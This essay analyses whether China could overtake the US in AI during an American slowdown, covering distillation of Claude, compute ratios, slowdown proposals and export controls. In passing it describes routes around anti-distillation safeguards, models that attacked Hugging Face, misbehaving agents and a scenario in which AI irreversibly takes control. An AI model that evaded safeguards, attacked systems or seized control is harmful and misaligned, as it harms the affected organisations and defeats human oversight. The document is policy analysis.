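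Nobody is likely to measure properly how much distillation helps. CNAS points out that a clean test would mean training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science and do worse on abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skills are the easiest to distil, or because Chinese companies concentrate on the skills that make money.

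### The disclosed campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

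Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed 6.4 billion tokens for the part of R1's training in which the model imitated good answers.

Anthropic's next disclosure, in September, involved about ten times as many messages. It reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million from its models in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them in three months, targeting software engineering and other long tasks. If those messages were as long as the ones in February, Alibaba collected between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

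These numbers come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw the practice. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, though Google didn't name the companies. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

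Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters report. They have a point, since American developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and the purpose.

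The number of messages doesn't show how much the companies gained. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert says the impact of the February campaigns is probably very mixed. He says much distillation is unglamorous refining of existing data, which several companies' models can do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on an AI researcher's blog, goes further, arguing that although outputs from frontier models give a new model a good start in reasoning, they aren't the main driver of Chinese progress and losing them wouldn't slow it much.

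CNAS replies that firms in one of China's most competitive markets would hardly run such large distillation operations if they gained nothing from them. That is true, but it shows only that the gains are worth the cost. Sending questions to Claude costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so a company would do it as readily for a gain of one month as for six.

ByteDance may provide a partial test of IFP's estimate. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was fear of the White House. Another, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was his view that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If ByteDance keeps pace with Chinese rivals that still distil, the estimate is probably too high. The test is only partial because ByteDance also has far more money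 and rented compute than a company like DeepSeek.

### Blocking distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning of their models, which is the most valuable material for a follower. They also use classifiers (programs that sort requests) to flag extraction attempts, and they check any reasoning that a customer's software sends back to them. Anthropic has begun to charge for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says that testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

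These are the companies' own figures, and even a 99 percent cut might leave a useful amount. Cutting 180 million messages by 90 percent would leave 18 million, more than all the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, so a cut of that size might not hurt very much. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.8 million, over twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment with small models. But matching a frontier model takes far more data than that experiment did, so a 99 percent cut would hurt if it lasted.

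Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers, called "transfer stations", that offer access to Claude through foreign proxies and in some cases sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that student models trained on these reconstructions improve greatly.

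Anthropic may also never see a distillation campaign that reaches Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, because, as CNAS notes, Amazon promises its customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model and published its own, other Chinese companies can distil from that model.

Hiding a model's reasoning does least to stop others copying its coding skill. When Claude works on a programmer's computer, its commands to edit files and run tests have to be visible because that computer carries them out. A Chinese laboratory can record the commands and the finished code, run the tests to see which attempts worked, and train on those. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is also where China has followed most closely. Coding matters more than most skills because AI research is largely writing software, so a laboratory can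 use a good coding model to build the next one.

According to Tom's Hardware, the gap between the two countries' models could now grow to about nine months because of the defences against distillation and tighter rules on renting chips. That would fit IFP's estimate but wouldn't prove it. Anthropic described its stronger defences in October and Washington restricted rentals in November, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

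### Other ways to follow

ChinaTalk calls all such gains drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. One such gain is cheaper training material. Frontier laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check on whether the model succeeded. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely, and far more cheaply, a few months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits and pays a tenth of the price for the same training, which leaves it money to spend elsewhere. Any company that can accept being a few months late has the same kind of advantage.

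Published research and gossip help too. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although Google DeepMind had disclosed little about how it worked. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI's rough guess is that R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, took a tenth of o1's training compute.

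Ho doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and by then the leader would have moved on. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. American companies also get ideas from China, since they read Chinese papers.

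Theft is the hardest channel to assess. ChinaTalk and CNAS both mention espionage without estimating how much it has helped China. Its effect is also hard to express as an average, because a spy who copied the weights (parameters) of a finished frontier model would immediately give China that model, whatever the chip ratio.

### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

A rival explanation is that the controls themselves helped China catch up. Laboratories with few chips had to find ways to do more with each one, and DeepSeek found some. For example, its multi-head latent attention compresses what a model has to keep in memory while it processes a long text. According to AI Under Heaven, China leads the world in efficiency research. Ho accepts that scarcity may encourage risky experiments, because a small laboratory loses less than a big one when a training run fails.

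But efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps Chinese laboratories more than American ones, and there are good reasons to expect the opposite. Researchers have to test new ideas on many chips to see whether they work at scale, and experiments take up most of the compute at AI companies. A laboratory with ten times the compute can try many more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute the larger the model is. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. American companies also pay much better: a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

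The record mostly supports Ho. The transformer came from Google and the first reasoning model from OpenAI, both of which had plenty of compute. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American laboratories can adopt them and run them on more chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same argument and calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute". Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls, but Ho, who doesn't sell AI models, reaches a similar conclusion more hesitantly, allowing that a big breakthrough could overturn it.

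A better, though partial, explanation is that training one good model takes only a fraction of a company's compute. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), compares chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still make one excellent product, but not many. A Chinese company can put a large share of its chips into one model and do without the experiments and customers that American companies use their chips for.

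This can't be the whole answer, because the compute used in individual training runs differs a great deal too. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 18 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.1, released the same month, and about four times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though it labels its figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but at the end of that year GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored under 145.

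### How much Chinese speed depends on American speed

If Chinese laboratories recover half the expected lead by following American ones, some of their speed comes from American work. Distillation can only pass on skills that an American model already has, and second-hand training environments exist only because someone paid for new ones. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

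The comparison to a skier exaggerates China's dependence on American progress, because China has over two million H100-equivalents of its own. The steady gap since 2023 does not prove that dependence either. Two laboratories that never exchanged ideas would also stay a constant distance apart if their compute grew at the same rate, and Ho guesses that the ratio of American to Chinese compute has changed little.

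IFP's estimate implies that following is worth a limited number of months. A Chinese laboratory that lost the benefit completely would fall from about 6.5 months behind to about 13, and would then keep improving as fast as its own chips and researchers allowed. With the wider range that Ho's "several-fold" permits, it would fall back by three to ten months. An American slowdown would take away part of this benefit, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from, but they would still have their own chips.

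## Would China overtake during an American slowdown?

China would overtake only if a slowdown lasted long enough to use up the American lead. Halving the speed of American progress for six months would shrink that lead by about three months if Chinese laboratories kept their usual pace. A short slowdown therefore looks fairly safe, but a two-year one is much riskier. Whether China would catch up in that time depends mostly on how fast its laboratories can move with less American work to copy.

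### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the United States leads by L months. During the slowdown, American laboratories progress at speed s and Chinese laboratories at speed c, where 1 is each country's normal speed. The gap closes by c − s months every month, and China draws level after L/(c − s) months. This is arithmetic, not a published forecast, and it assumes both speeds stay constant.

The American lead averages seven months in Epoch AI's index. With that lead, if American laboratories worked at half speed and Chinese ones at full speed, China would catch up in 7/(1 − 0.5), or 14 months. If the Americans stopped altogether, it would take seven months.

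China would probably slow down too, because it would have fewer new American models to learn from. If its speed, c, drops to 0.75, the same seven-month lead lasts 28 months, and if c drops to 0.5, China never catches up. The table shows how long China would take to catch up with American laboratories working at half speed. Four months is the low end of current estimates of the lead, and Tom's Hardware thinks it could grow to nine months after the restrictions of late 2026.

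| Chinese speed | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 16 months | 28 months | 36 months |
| 0.6 | 40 months | 70 months | 90 months |
| 0.5 | never | never | never |

Nobody has measured how much China's AI progress would slow if American progress did, but there are forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. At the midpoint of that range, China would cover six months of progress in twelve, which is half the normal speed. IFP similarly thinks China would be about 13 months behind if it could rely only on its own compute.

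If Chinese progress falls to half speed when American progress stops, it might fall to about three-quarters speed when American progress halves, which gives the 28 months in the table. A Chinese laboratory seven months behind when the slowdown begins would still have seven months of American models to learn from, so it would keep moving at nearly full speed for a while and slow down as the gap narrowed.

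The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure the American lead. The backward-looking gap, which most published figures measure, is the time since American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap determines when China would overtake, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips and talent. In its estimate for a halt, the AI Futures Project puts the backward-looking gap at four to eight months and the forward-looking gap at about twelve.

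A newsletter post by mtslive, in *America First*, considers the extreme case of Chinese dependence, in which Chinese progress simply follows American progress. In that case, c would equal s, and the United States could slow AI everywhere without a treaty. The author admits this is speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American models.

China's dependence is unlikely to be that complete. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, argues that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories make real innovations of their own. By his account, as many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese. Researchers this capable would keep making progress even if OpenAI stopped.

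### What a cut in research compute would cost

Many proposals would slow American laboratories by limiting the compute they use for research. IFP equates a 16-fold compute advantage with a lead of about 13 months. At that rate, each halving of American research compute would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months.

1. Cutting research compute to a quarter means halving it twice, so the American advantage falls from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1.
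2. Two doublings remain, worth 6.5 months of lead.
3. If China recovers half of that by copying, as IFP estimates it does now, the lead falls to about three months.

The result is much worse for the United States if the comparison starts from Parrack's 3.5 to 1 compute ratio between a leading American laboratory and a leading Chinese one. That ratio gives the American laboratory a lead of just under six months. If its compute were cut to a quarter, it would have 0.875 times the compute of its Chinese rival and would be nearly three weeks behind.

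| Research compute the American side keeps | Lead starting from 16 to 1 | The same, if copying recovers half | Lead starting from 3.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | about 6 months |
| Half | about 10 months | about 5 months | about 2.5 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | about 3 months | nearly 3 weeks behind |
| A tenth | about 2 months | about 1 month | about 5 months behind |

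Neither IFP nor Parrack calculated these figures. The calculations assume that the historical relation between compute and ability still holds when a laboratory gives up compute, that both sides devote the same share of their chips to research before the cut, and that China does not change its plans. The last column leaves out copying. If copying closed half of that lead too, the United States would be about three months ahead today, less than half the lead Epoch AI measures.

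The three-month figure could be too high, because IFP's estimate could also mean that copying is worth a fixed fourfold increase in chips. In that case, a chip ratio of 4 to 1 would leave no lead. The lead would probably be somewhere between zero and three months, since a follower has less to copy as it gets closer, and copying can't take it past the leader.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, suggests that compute might matter somewhat less. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every two months if the author weights the levels by judgement, and every 2.9 months if he takes the median. At those rates, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would be 8 to 12 months behind, and each halving of the leader's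 compute would shorten its lead by two to three months. The lead from compute would be shorter to begin with, but cutting the leader's compute to a quarter would still leave half of that lead. Developers may have trained some of the models in this data on the outputs of stronger ones, so the figures probably include some copying.

The size of the American lead also depends on whether the limit grows. If American laboratories may use a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have used, their research compute still rises as they build data centres, so the lead shrinks once and then stays about the same. Under a fixed ceiling, the lead keeps shrinking because Chinese compute keeps growing. IFP expects China's stock of compute to grow by 91 percent in 2027, so a year under a fixed ceiling would shorten the lead by about three more months.

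The AI Futures Project has proposed a particularly deep cut. Once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, the company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. The remaining 5 percent could go to making models more capable, and the group assumes the safety research would add about as much to capabilities as that 5 percent. A company that had been using half its compute for research would be down to a fifth of its former effort and would lose about 7.5 months. If the American advantage started at 16 to 1, a lead of 5.5 months would remain before accounting for copying, but if it started at 3.5 to 1, China would be almost two months ahead.

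Chinese laboratories could also read the published research, including any advances in capability. The AI Futures Project says domestic slowdowns can gain "at most a year or so". On these figures, gaining even a year requires the larger of the two ratios.

### Parrack's case that the United States can afford it

Parrack thinks the United States could use up its lead in models and then rebuild it with its lead in compute. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and employ more AI systems as researchers. Research speeds up less than proportionally, because some work has to wait for earlier results. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

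On that estimate, an American laboratory could match its Chinese rival's speed with 29 percent of its own compute. If it used 57 percent for research, twice as much as its rival, it would move about 1.4 times as fast. It could put the remaining 43 percent into safety and security, and its lead would still grow.

This is far more optimistic than the calculation based on IFP's figures. For IFP, extra compute puts a laboratory a certain distance ahead, while for Parrack it makes the laboratory faster, so its lead should keep growing. If the American laboratory's compute were cut to a quarter, it would move at about 93 percent of its rival's speed under Parrack's relation, and a seven-month lead would take almost nine years to disappear.

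The record since 2023 fits IFP's treatment better. A lab that did research 1.9 times as fast as its rivals should have kept pulling away from them, but the gap has stayed at around seven months. Parrack could answer that Chinese copying hides the difference, or that the difference will appear only as AI does more of the research. He may be right about both, but it would be unwise to base a slowdown lasting years on an advantage that hasn't shown up yet.

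His argument about security is stronger. Citing a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, he says that frontier laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. A laboratory that gave up three months of a seven-month lead to secure its models would still be four months ahead, while one that rushed ahead and lost its best model to theft would have almost no lead left.

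The AI Futures Project makes the same point and thinks that slowing down while quickly improving security could even lengthen the American lead by the time AI surpasses humans. This works only if companies use the time to improve security, which a cap on research compute doesn't require. Better security might also annoy their researchers or slow the companies down further.

Parrack also suggests that a steady pace may lose little time overall, because racing causes serious setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after the summer's incidents and largely restarted once they had stronger safeguards. A slowdown that prevented such accidents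 would make up some of the time it lost, but one bad year at one company is weak evidence that it would make up all of it.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two slowdown scenarios. In the first, the government restricts research inputs or methods, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. As in the calculation above, a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect, especially against a rival short of chips.

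The AI Futures Project suggests limiting automated AI research by allowing companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. China's best models are about as good as American models released seven months earlier, and American companies may hold finished models for another two months before release. If so, Chinese researchers would have AI assistants about as good as the ones American researchers could use. The United States would still have its advantage in chips. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also preserve most of its advantage in assistants.

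In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. The author estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind the public American models and nine months behind the best American models, released or not. Suppose American companies hold every model back for six more months.

If Chinese laboratories gained nothing from American models, delaying the release of those models would not slow them. They would be only one month behind the public models, but still nine months behind the best models inside American companies. If they depended completely on American models, they would stay seven months behind the public models and fall 15 months behind the internal ones. The real outcome should be between these extremes, so ChinaTalk thinks release delays would preserve the gap with the internal models and might widen it. Governments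 could combine delays with limits on compute to recover some of the lead lost to those limits.

Delaying releases has drawbacks beyond any effect on the American lead. American companies would lose revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. The model weights held by American companies would become more valuable to thieves. IFP warns that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power in a few companies. A longer wait before release also would not have stopped the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, because they had not been released.

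### What if China pools its chips?

A slowdown would give Beijing a strong reason to pool China's scattered chips in one project. In the AI Futures Project's pooling scenario, the leading American company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as such a project, a lead of two to three months by IFP's conversion. If the company then halved its research compute, China would be level or slightly ahead.

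The usual reply to this serious objection is that China would be slow to pool its chips, but that only partly answers it. The AI Futures Project treats pooling within about two years as a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Beijing also could not requisition the chips rented in Malaysia, which make up about a fifth of IFP's total for China.

Since 2022 China has been building a National Unified Computing Power Network, which CSIS compares to an electricity grid and calls China's most ambitious effort to centralise compute. The network can send each job to whichever site has spare chips, which helps with experiments and with serving users. It is less useful for training one large model, because chips that train together have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. To train such a model, China would have to move chips or build much larger sites, and Epoch AI would probably see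 the construction in satellite images.

Pooling would take chips away from companies that use them to serve customers, which would hurt the rest of China's economy. Washington could also respond by letting American companies combine their efforts. But that would take months of legal and commercial negotiation, so a government planning a long slowdown would have to prepare for it in advance.

### What if the controls fail midway?

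The American lead would shrink if China gained chips while American laboratories held back. Doubling China's compute shortens the lead by about 3.25 months, as much as halving American compute does. ByteDance and Alibaba asked to send 1.12 million H200s to their overseas data centres. Approving the request would have raised China's compute by about a quarter on IFP's count, or 40 percent on ChinaTalk's, and shortened the lead by between one month and a month and a half.

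In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Washington leaves loopholes in its export controls open and Chinese companies use them to catch up with the frontier. The AI Futures Project thinks mediocre enforcement would leave the United States with a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks almost to nothing by 2030, while robust enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later.

American laboratories would not have to keep to the slowdown if this happened. Imported chips take time to ship, install and put to use, and companies that had diverted compute to customers could switch it back to research much faster. The AI Futures Project relies on this option and says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

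The option is less useful if Washington notices late. After a long slowdown, a company would also have to plan and train a new model, which takes months. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign AI development, and a slowdown would make that much more urgent.

### What if AI speeds up AI research?

So far, a month of lead has been worth the same at any point. That would change if AI began to do most AI research and each generation of models built the next one faster. A short lead at the right moment could then grow very quickly.

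Suppose that research accelerates sharply once models reach a certain level of ability. If American laboratories have a seven-month lead and slow to half speed, they reach that level first only if it is less than seven months of normal progress ahead of their present models. If it is four months ahead, they reach it in eight months and the Chinese laboratories in eleven. If it is ten months ahead, the Americans need 20 months and the Chinese only 17, so China would benefit from the acceleration first.

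The evidence on whether such a jump is coming is mixed. IFP reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect fully automated AI research by 2028, and that a simple model from METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, projects that more than 99 percent of research tasks will be automated by 2032. Anthropic's tests show its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also acknowledges that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress.

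Compute would probably limit any acceleration, because automated researchers still have to test their ideas on chips. The AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, each as good as the best humans, and found that progress would be only 25 times faster. Chips would then matter more than talent, which favours the United States as long as it uses them for research. A slowdown would give up part of that advantage just as it became most valuable.

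The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is more useful late in AI development than early, because more capable AI can help with the safety work. In its hypothetical example, going from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. It thinks strict risk limits could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead.

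These numbers are illustrations, and the group says it is highly uncertain about them. The two sides disagree about which danger is greater. Someone who thinks racing carries around a 75 percent chance of disaster will accept a considerable risk that China overtakes the United States. Sacks and others worry more about a Chinese victory, so they see the possibility that China might accelerate as a reason not to give up any of the American lead.

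### Does deployment matter more than the best model?

A country can trail slightly in models and still use far more AI. Astral Codex Ten divides the race into compute, models and applications, and expects applications in manufacturing and weapons to matter most to the balance of power between states. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) argues that China's chip shortage affects its best models less than it affects how widely China can deploy AI, how many approaches it can try and how much it can offer customers abroad.

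Parrack's second argument is that with nine times China's compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, even if the two countries' models were equally good. He says this would be enough to run several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

He then supposes that China spends half its compute on research. If one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. That ratio is correct for one laboratory. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, China spends 0.5 on research and has 0.5 left, while the United States has 8.5 left. If four American laboratories each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

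But Parrack calls this a small fraction of each laboratory's compute, which seems too optimistic. Based on the AI Futures Project's compute shares for 2024, Google would have about 1.8 units and OpenAI 0.6 to 1.2. Matching 0.5 units would take more than a quarter of Google's compute and two-fifths to four-fifths of OpenAI's.

Nine times as many workers is a great advantage for writing software or designing drugs. It helps less in cyberattacks, where one very capable attacker may need only a single opening. China's supply of chips doesn't limit the spread of its models abroad, because most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and foreign companies run them on their own hardware. Chan notes that Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

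But if China's models pulled a month or two ahead, the result would be less disastrous than the word "overtake" suggests. The United States would still have most of the world's AI chips for deploying its own models, and it could learn from the models that Chinese companies publish. That might not be enough if research were accelerating, or if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models once they were ahead.

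### Does China want to overtake?

Opponents of a slowdown also tend to assume that China would try to overtake the United States. According to Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their "AI Plus" programme is aimed at those uses. The military and security services also want AI.

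Chan describes China as running several races at once. Its companies are working to make models cheaper to run and to get people around the world to use them. Beijing also prioritizes AI in physical machines, where China's factories and supply chains give it an advantage. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and such machines are among the main targets of a new $138 billion state-backed investment fund. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) similarly argues that talk of a single race oversimplifies what the two countries want.

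If Chan is right, an American slowdown wouldn't necessarily make China race for the lead. A company that follows at a distance gets good models cheaply, and that may be enough for a country mainly interested in using AI. Leading costs far more, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A Chinese attempt to lead would therefore probably need a lot of state money.

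But Chan attributes these aims partly to the shortage of chips and capital. A country that can't reach the frontier first has good reason to pursue other goals, and might reconsider if American laboratories slowed down and the frontier came within reach. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about building AGI. Beijing could also change its priorities much faster than it could build chip factories, so American planners would be safer relying on the chip shortage than on China's stated aims.

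Beijing is trying to end that chip shortage regardless of how it plans to use AI. Chan compares its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project, and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the export controls.

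## Would the controls last as long as the slowdown?

The controls on the best chipmaking machines would probably outlast a slowdown of one or two years. The block on EUV machines has held since 2019 under presidents of both parties. The rules on selling finished chips are less dependable, because Washington has made five major changes to them since April 2025, three of which loosened them. China's factories are unlikely to end the country's chip shortage within two years, but Beijing could ease it much sooner by accepting American chips that it now turns away.

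### Washington's changes of course

| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 | tighter |
| May 2025 | withdraws the diffusion rule, which would have limited rented computing | looser |
| July 2025 | allows H20 sales again | looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | approves H200 sales and writes a rule for them | looser |
| November 2026 | restricts rented computing and foundry work for Chinese designers | tighter |

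The longest stretch without a major change was the ten months after the H200 rule, which is less than half of a two-year slowdown.

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. The reversal surprised Washington more than the block had surprised Nvidia's customers. In March 2025, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy magazine. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

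After meeting Xi Jinping, Trump went much further, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's peak computing speed is more than six times that of the H20, which his administration had refused to let Nvidia sell to China eight months earlier. At the start of December, Chhabra had urged senators to resist such sales.

BIS issued the rule for these sales in January 2026. It now reviews each application separately instead of presuming that it will refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A seller may ship to China no more than half the quantity it ships to American customers for domestic use, and the shipments may not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to those customers. Buyers have to screen their own users, and an independent US laboratory has to test the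 chips. Washington also collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States.

The tightening of November 2026 came out of a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after the press revealed that he had had an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a firm that studies China's economy, recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the new rule on rented computing themselves. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also attributes the rule to the scandal.

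If a scandal produced the rule, the rule could weaken once the scandal fades. Huang was out for only 11 days. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him after receiving "input from senior levels of the United States government", and Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return.

While Huang was away, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia made the decision itself, and the government's January rule still allows the sales. Huang has long argued for them, and in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese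 market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Nvidia has less financial reason to oppose the controls now than it might have during an American slowdown. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jefferies, an investment bank, expects the new rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but that Kress said it would cost nothing because Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. If laboratories bought fewer chips during a slowdown, Nvidia would have some to spare and more reason to lobby for sales to China, and it could more easily show that those sales took nothing from American customers. This wouldn't happen if the laboratories kept buying chips and used them to serve customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

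### Putting the controls into law

BIS can rewrite its own rules whenever the president wants, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Four bills would put parts of the controls into law, and all have broad bipartisan support, according to *Beyond Chips*, a review by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum. Amodei has asked Congress to pass three of them.

- The Chip Security Act would require stronger tracking of advanced chips and oblige companies to report suspected misuse. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed it.
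- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on exporting the most advanced chips into law and ease exports to trusted allies.
- The MATCH Act would stop restricted companies from buying chipmaking equipment through subsidiaries and press allies to adopt similar controls.
- The Remote Access Security Act would settle the legal doubt hanging over the November rule.

The MATCH Act also targets Chinese toolmakers. Its sponsors argue in the findings that these companies should not be allowed to use American or allied parts (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

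Some lawmakers want to attach these provisions to the annual defence bill, which is probably their quickest route, because any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. Democrats won the November midterm elections, so the new Congress may be more willing to constrain Trump. The Hindustan Times reports that lawmakers are also considering giving Congress the power to block individual export licences. That would matter more than another list of banned chips because Congress could stop a single large sale.

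A statute would make the controls harder to repeal but couldn't make an unwilling administration enforce them. The Commerce Department already had the power to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. It stalled for months and added the company on 23 November, after the scandal.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, has also had discouraging results. In November 2025 it recommended replacing the "presumption of denial" for AI chip exports with a stricter "policy of denial", according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Two months later BIS moved in the opposite direction and started approving H200 exports.

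In November 2026 the Commission tried again, recommending rules against any chip export to China that would divert manufacturing or AI capacity from the United States. The January rule already has a similar condition, but a strict version would stop nearly all sales while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, and fewer if a slowdown reduced American demand. The Commission justifies acting by arguing that the controls are the main reason for the gap in computing power, according to the summary of its report in UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

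### Beijing turns the chips away

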